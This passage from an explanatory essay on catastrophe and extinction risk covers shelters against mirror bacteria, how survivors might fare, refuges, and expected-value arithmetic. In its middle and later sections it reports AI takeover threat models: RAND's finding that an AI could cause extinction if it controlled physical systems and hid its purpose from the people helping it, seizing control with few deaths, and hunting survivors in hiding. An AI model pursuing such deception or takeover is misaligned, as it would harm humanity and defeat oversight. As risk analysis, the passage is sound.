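Ulrik Horn, who co-wrote the RAND study, proposed the simplest home shelter. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10 000* describes an inflated plastic tent with two rooms, an air lock and several filters in a row. At that price, one for each of America's roughly 130 million households would cost about $1.3 trillion. In *Last Line of Defense*, an earlier version of the proposal, Horn was moderately confident that such filters could let through only one particle in 100 trillion. If outdoor air held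 a million bacteria per cubic metre, someone inside would inhale one about every 11,000 years. As in any filtered shelter, leaks and contaminated supplies would matter far more than what passed through the filters. Horn thinks most effort should, for now, go into preventing mirror bacteria.

### What works without warning

| Measure | Time needed to start using it | Electricity | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
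| Air cleaning already in daily use | None | Yes, except for open windows | New filters or lamps |
| Mask within reach | Under a minute | No | Good fit, spare filters |
| Mask in a national stockpile | About a week, if all goes well | No | Drivers and a distribution plan |
| Taped-up room | Minutes | No | Fresh air within hours |
| Filtered room, already built | About two minutes | Yes, constantly | Food, water, spare filters |
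| Safe-zone kit in storage | Probably days or weeks | Yes, constantly | The same, plus workers outdoors |
| Genetic early detection | None, and it may give nine days' notice | Yes | Daily samples and laboratory staff |

If an airborne poison killed people within an hour, clean air would protect only those already breathing it or able to reach it within minutes. Protection that is always in place can do more against an infection with a hidden phase. Suppose cleaner air halved the number of people each case infects, from 3 to 1.5. The infection would then take 282 days to reach the whole world instead of 104, by the formula used earlier for an invented disease. That would give people months more to find the infection, so this part of Buterin's case for defence depends least on what a hostile AI does later.

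These measures are for disease and some other airborne hazards, such as radioactive dust and certain gases. They do little against a nuclear blast. They don't prevent famine either, because people who stay at home still need someone to grow and deliver their food. An attacker looking for survivors could also cut off the electricity or slit the plastic.

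## Who would survive without refuges, and what refuges would add

If a catastrophe got past every mask, filter and closed border and killed 99.99 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people, about 820,000 would survive. An attacker who wanted to kill everyone would have to keep finding ways to kill nine-tenths of the survivors.

| Share of people who die | Survivors worldwide | Survivors in a city of 10 million |
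|---|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million | 1 million |
| 99% | 82 million | 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | 10 |

The right-hand column assumes that everyone has the same chance of surviving, as they might if a few people happened to be resistant to a disease. If 99.99 percent of people died, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor on average, and more than a third of such towns would have none. If people survived because they lived somewhere remote, they would already be in groups of people who knew one another and the land, which would give them a much better start.

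### Whether the survivors would last

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez asked how likely the collapse of civilisation would be to kill all the survivors of a catastrophe within about a generation. She considered catastrophes that kill 50, 90 and 99.99 percent of people, and thought extinction unlikely in each case, though she was least sure about the 99.99 percent case. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000.

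Rodriguez is optimistic partly because of leftover food. At 210 kg of corn per person per year, 820,000 people would need about 170,000 tonnes annually, while American stores usually hold about 40 million tonnes just before the harvest. Spoilage and distance would be bigger problems than quantity. She expects leftover supplies to last between one and ten years, which would give people time to learn to farm.

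The survivors might not learn to feed themselves fast enough. More than 100 men of John Franklin's Arctic expedition died in the 1840s in a region where Inuit hunters had lived for generations. But Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers. If the survivors were a random sample of humanity, 100,000 to 200,000 of them would already know how to grow their own food.

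She also points out that survivors would live in many separate groups. If each of k groups has a probability q of dying out, independently of the others, the chance that all of them die out is

q^k

Suppose 820,000 survivors form 820 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is about one in 3,800. If the survivors instead form 82 groups of 10,000, and each still has a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of losing every group rises to 44 percent. Larger groups ought to be safer, though, so the chance for each would probably be below 99 percent.

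This arithmetic works for local droughts, floods and quarrels, but not for anything that threatens all the groups at once, such as a dark sky, mirror bacteria in the soil, or an AI searching for survivors. If there were a 10 percent chance of something that no group could survive, the risk of extinction would be at least 10 percent however many groups there were.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

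In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND published a study of whether AI could kill every human. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

They found no plausible way to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone because people are too scattered. There aren't enough warheads to contaminate all farmland, and the fires would put less soot into the atmosphere than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did.

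The team couldn't rule out engineered disease. Vermeer thinks that lethality close to 100 percent is probably possible, but that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening. The AI would have to infect those communities or kill them another way.

The third case, deliberately overheating the planet, came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, though the team wasn't sure what an AI would contribute to such a plan. Making that much gas and warming the planet would take years, so this catastrophe couldn't happen within hours or days.

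An attacker might combine a disease with nuclear weapons, but the weapons would kill far fewer people after the disease had spread. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's suggestion that a disease might not need to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear weapons then hit the remaining population centres. In the largest nuclear war described earlier, each weapon kills about 82,000 people on average. If a disease had already killed 99 percent of the people in every target, each weapon would kill about 820, and all 12,200 warheads would kill about ten million of the 82 million survivors.

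Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the necessary physical systems, could get people's help while hiding its purpose, and could keep running without people.

The study is less reassuring than some readers have taken it to be. The L.A. Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that Vermeer now calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they depend on assumptions that nobody can test. According to the column, the RAND researchers thought they probably should rule extinction out. But Vermeer wrote in 2025 that the idea was "not absurd", and that someone might build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. The study also barely addresses the death of most people, and a plan that left 820,000 survivors would count as a failure by its definition.

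The Existential Risk Observatory, which warns about such dangers, replied that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in May 1940, they killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, and the country surrendered. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. The organisation also objected that RAND had no reason to assume a superintelligent AI would use only the three methods in the study.

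This is a good answer to the argument that people are too numerous and scattered to kill, because an AI that nobody could resist wouldn't need a weapon that reached everyone in one day. But it also weakens the case for expecting a sudden attack, because an AI that can take control with so few deaths has less reason to kill four billion people within hours.

### The refuges that already exist

Beckstead argued in 2015 that a refuge would be useful only if a global catastrophe happened, the people in the refuge survived it, and they could then help civilisation recover when nobody else could. He doubted that all three conditions would often be met, partly because many people already live in something like a refuge.

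The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, typically with crews of more than 100. One American company said about 10,000 people had access to its private shelters, designed to support them for six months to five years. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology and prefer to be left alone. Beckstead thought it would take a special effort to infect all of them.

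He then went through the catastrophes that researchers had proposed and asked what a new refuge would add.

| What the catastrophe does | Examples | What a refuge would add |
|---|---|---|
| Kills people even in refuges | Hostile AI, replicators that consume the biosphere | Very little |
| Leaves plenty of people and resources | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Very little |
| Damages the environment for a very long time | Extreme climate change, a nearby supernova | Very little, because people couldn't safely leave |
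| Stops most food production | Nuclear winter, a supervolcano | Perhaps a hidden food store |
| Breaks up society | A very deadly war or pandemic | Perhaps an organised group with skills and supplies |
| Kills everyone without special protection | A disease designed to kill everyone, cobalt bombs | Possibly the only survivors |

A refuge would hold little food compared with what remained in the world's grain stores, but its advantage would be that its food was hidden. If hungry people elsewhere fought over food, or shared it so evenly that everyone starved, a hidden group might be the only one with enough. Beckstead replies that a small armed group that seized a grain store could also have enough.

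He is a little more hopeful about refuges after a social collapse. Most farmers and engineers would be outside them, but the occupants might be the only people with the skills, food and tools in one place. Turchin and Green make a similar point about islands, where scattered survivors could gather and pass on what they know.

For the last row of the table, Beckstead mostly dismisses cobalt bombs, partly for the reasons James Arnold gave in 1950 and partly because he found no public record that anyone had built one. That leaves an engineered disease, which isolated peoples and submarine crews might survive even without refuges.

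His argument looks weaker now than in 2015, because researchers have since warned about mirror bacteria, which could reach isolated peoples and might still be there when submarine crews came ashore. A shelter with filtered air and years of food would then offer protection that existing refuges don't. But if the bacteria never died away, the occupants might have nowhere to go when the food ran out.

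### Putting numbers on a refuge

We can write Beckstead's argument as a product of probabilities. A new refuge lowers the chance of extinction over the next century by

C × B × (1 − X) × S × R

where each probability assumes that everything before it in the product has happened. These values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C | A global catastrophe happens | 10% |
| B | It would kill everyone without unusual protection | 10% |
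| X | Submarine crews, isolated peoples or others survive and rebuild anyway | 80% |
| S | The people in the new refuge survive | 50% |
| R | They manage to rebuild a lasting population | 30% |

The product is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0003

or three chances in 10,000. Without the refuge, the chance of extinction from this source is 0.2 percent, and with it 0.17 percent, so the refuge removes 15 percent of the risk. If there were no existing refuges (X = 0), the new one would be worth five times as much. If B were 1 percent instead of 10, it would be worth a tenth as much. One supporter of island refuges guesses that they would help in fewer than 1 percent of possible catastrophes.

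X and S are also likely to rise and fall together. A catastrophe that kills every submarine crew may well kill people in a bunker too. The new refuge should therefore be as different as possible from existing ones, so that it doesn't fail for the same reason.

### Counting future people

Suppose the refuge holds 150 people and costs $50 billion over the century. Building it would cost $20 billion, ten times Jebari's price for a submarine, and running it would cost $300 million a year. The values above give it a 0.5 percent chance of saving its occupants from a catastrophe that would otherwise kill them. It would save an average of 0.75 lives, at about $67 billion each, which would make it a terrible investment for protecting people alive today.

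The result changes completely if we count people who haven't been born. Suppose that if humanity survives, another 100 billion people will live, which would take less than 800 years at today's birth rate. Reducing the chance of extinction by 0.0003 would then save 30 million future lives on average, at about $1,700 each.

Baum and colleagues make this case for refuges, though without these figures. They argue that permanent harm to civilisation would be immensely bad because countless future generations would be lost, so even a small group of survivors could matter enormously. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a famous version of the argument in 1984. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone, and thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors.

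Most people don't seem to share Parfit's view. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes surveys of about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They thought extinction was bad and that we should prevent it, but most didn't think going from near-extinction to extinction was worse than going from no catastrophe to near-extinction. More of them agreed with Parfit when asked to think about the long-term consequences, so part of the disagreement may come from what people have in mind when they answer. But someone can think carefully about the future and still believe that extinction is bad mainly because of the people it kills.

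Even for someone who agrees with Parfit, a price of $1,700 per future life doesn't show that a refuge is the best use of the money. Prevention would protect the same future people, and it would match the refuge in the example if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe from 10 percent to 8.5 percent. If each such catastrophe killed at least a tenth of humanity, that reduction would also prevent at least 12 million direct deaths on average, compared with fewer than one for the refuge. Nobody knows whether spending $50 billion on prevention could lower the risk that much.

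Beckstead guessed that refuges would do less good than ordinary work on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, adding to the food and skills available after a catastrophe, or testing ways to produce food quickly when crops fail. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, also supports prevention. It concludes that the harm nuclear war and pandemics could do strongly justifies preventing them, even though it is unclear whether either could kill everyone.

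### Spending on every layer

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend putting significant effort into three layers of defence: preventing catastrophes, responding before they become global, and helping humanity survive those that do. In their formula for the chance of extinction, p = c × g × e, cutting all three factors by 30 percent leaves

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34

of the original risk, which is about the same as cutting one of them by two-thirds. If the first improvements to each layer are the cheapest, spreading the money will usually do more than spending it all on one.

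That is a good argument for working on survival, which has had much less attention than prevention. It doesn't necessarily favour refuges, because stored food, seeds and farming skills belong to the same layer and could help far more people. Another concern in the paper is that some conditions weaken several layers without threatening extinction themselves. A war between major powers, for example, could make it harder to prevent an engineered disease, coordinate a response and get supplies to survivors.

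### If something is looking for survivors

Unlike radiation or disease, an AI might search for people who are hiding, as Consensus-1's drones do in *AI 2027*. Beckstead thought an AI that had defeated the rest of humanity would have little trouble destroying a refuge.

The same calculation applies to secret refuges as to an attacker's hidden sites. If an AI has a 1 percent chance of finding a refuge each year, the refuge has about a 37 percent chance of staying hidden for a century. With ten such refuges, the chance that at least one is still hidden by then is 99 percent. After a thousand years, that chance falls to about one in 2,300. Building more refuges would make them take longer to find, but an AI that can wait indefinitely will probably find them all.

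Ten refuges may not offer ten independent chances of survival, either. Construction would leave contracts, delivery records and satellite pictures, and former occupants would remember where they had lived. An AI that had read the files on every government computer might have all ten locations on the first day. A reactor's waste heat could also reveal a refuge's location.

A refuge would be much more useful against an AI that attacked before it could survive on its own. The AI's chips might last five to seven years if the power didn't fail first. If the AI had a 10 percent chance of finding a refuge each year, the refuge would have about a 48 percent chance of lasting seven years. By then, no AI would be left to hunt the occupants when they came out.

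### Who gets a place

If one refuge took 150 people a year by lottery from the whole world, each person's chance of a place that year would be about one in 55 million. Jebari's lottery would be fairer than selling apartments in a missile silo, but neither would protect most of the people whose taxes paid for it. For the same $50 billion, governments could buy five times as many reusable masks as they would need to equip the world's essential workers.

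Keeping others out would be harder to justify after a catastrophe than before one. In 1961, when Americans were building fallout shelters at home, the Jesuit priest L. C. McHugh argued that a family could rightly use force against neighbours who tried to break in. Many readers were appalled. A refuge meant to preserve the species has a stronger reason to refuse people than a family does, since one infected visitor could kill everyone inside, but the people refused might not accept that reason.

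Refuges could also make disaster more likely if the people responsible for preventing it expect to be safe in them. In the invented example, if this complacency raised the chance of a global catastrophe from 10 percent to about 11.8 percent, it would cancel the refuge's whole effect on the risk of extinction and increase the expected number of deaths by millions.

A lottery for 150 places seems unlikely to cause this, since hardly anyone could count on winning one. It is more likely with bunkers for presidents, generals and the owners of technology companies, who might take more chances if they and their families had somewhere to go. There is little direct evidence that shelters change such decisions, but keeping decision-makers out of a refuge would have almost no downside and would remove the temptation.

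Relying on uncontacted peoples raises a different problem of fairness, because nobody has asked them to be humanity's reserve. They often have little immunity to common diseases, so visiting them to ask, or to help them prepare, could start a deadly epidemic. The best way to protect them is to keep loggers, miners and missionaries off their land, which would be worth doing even if no global catastrophe ever came.
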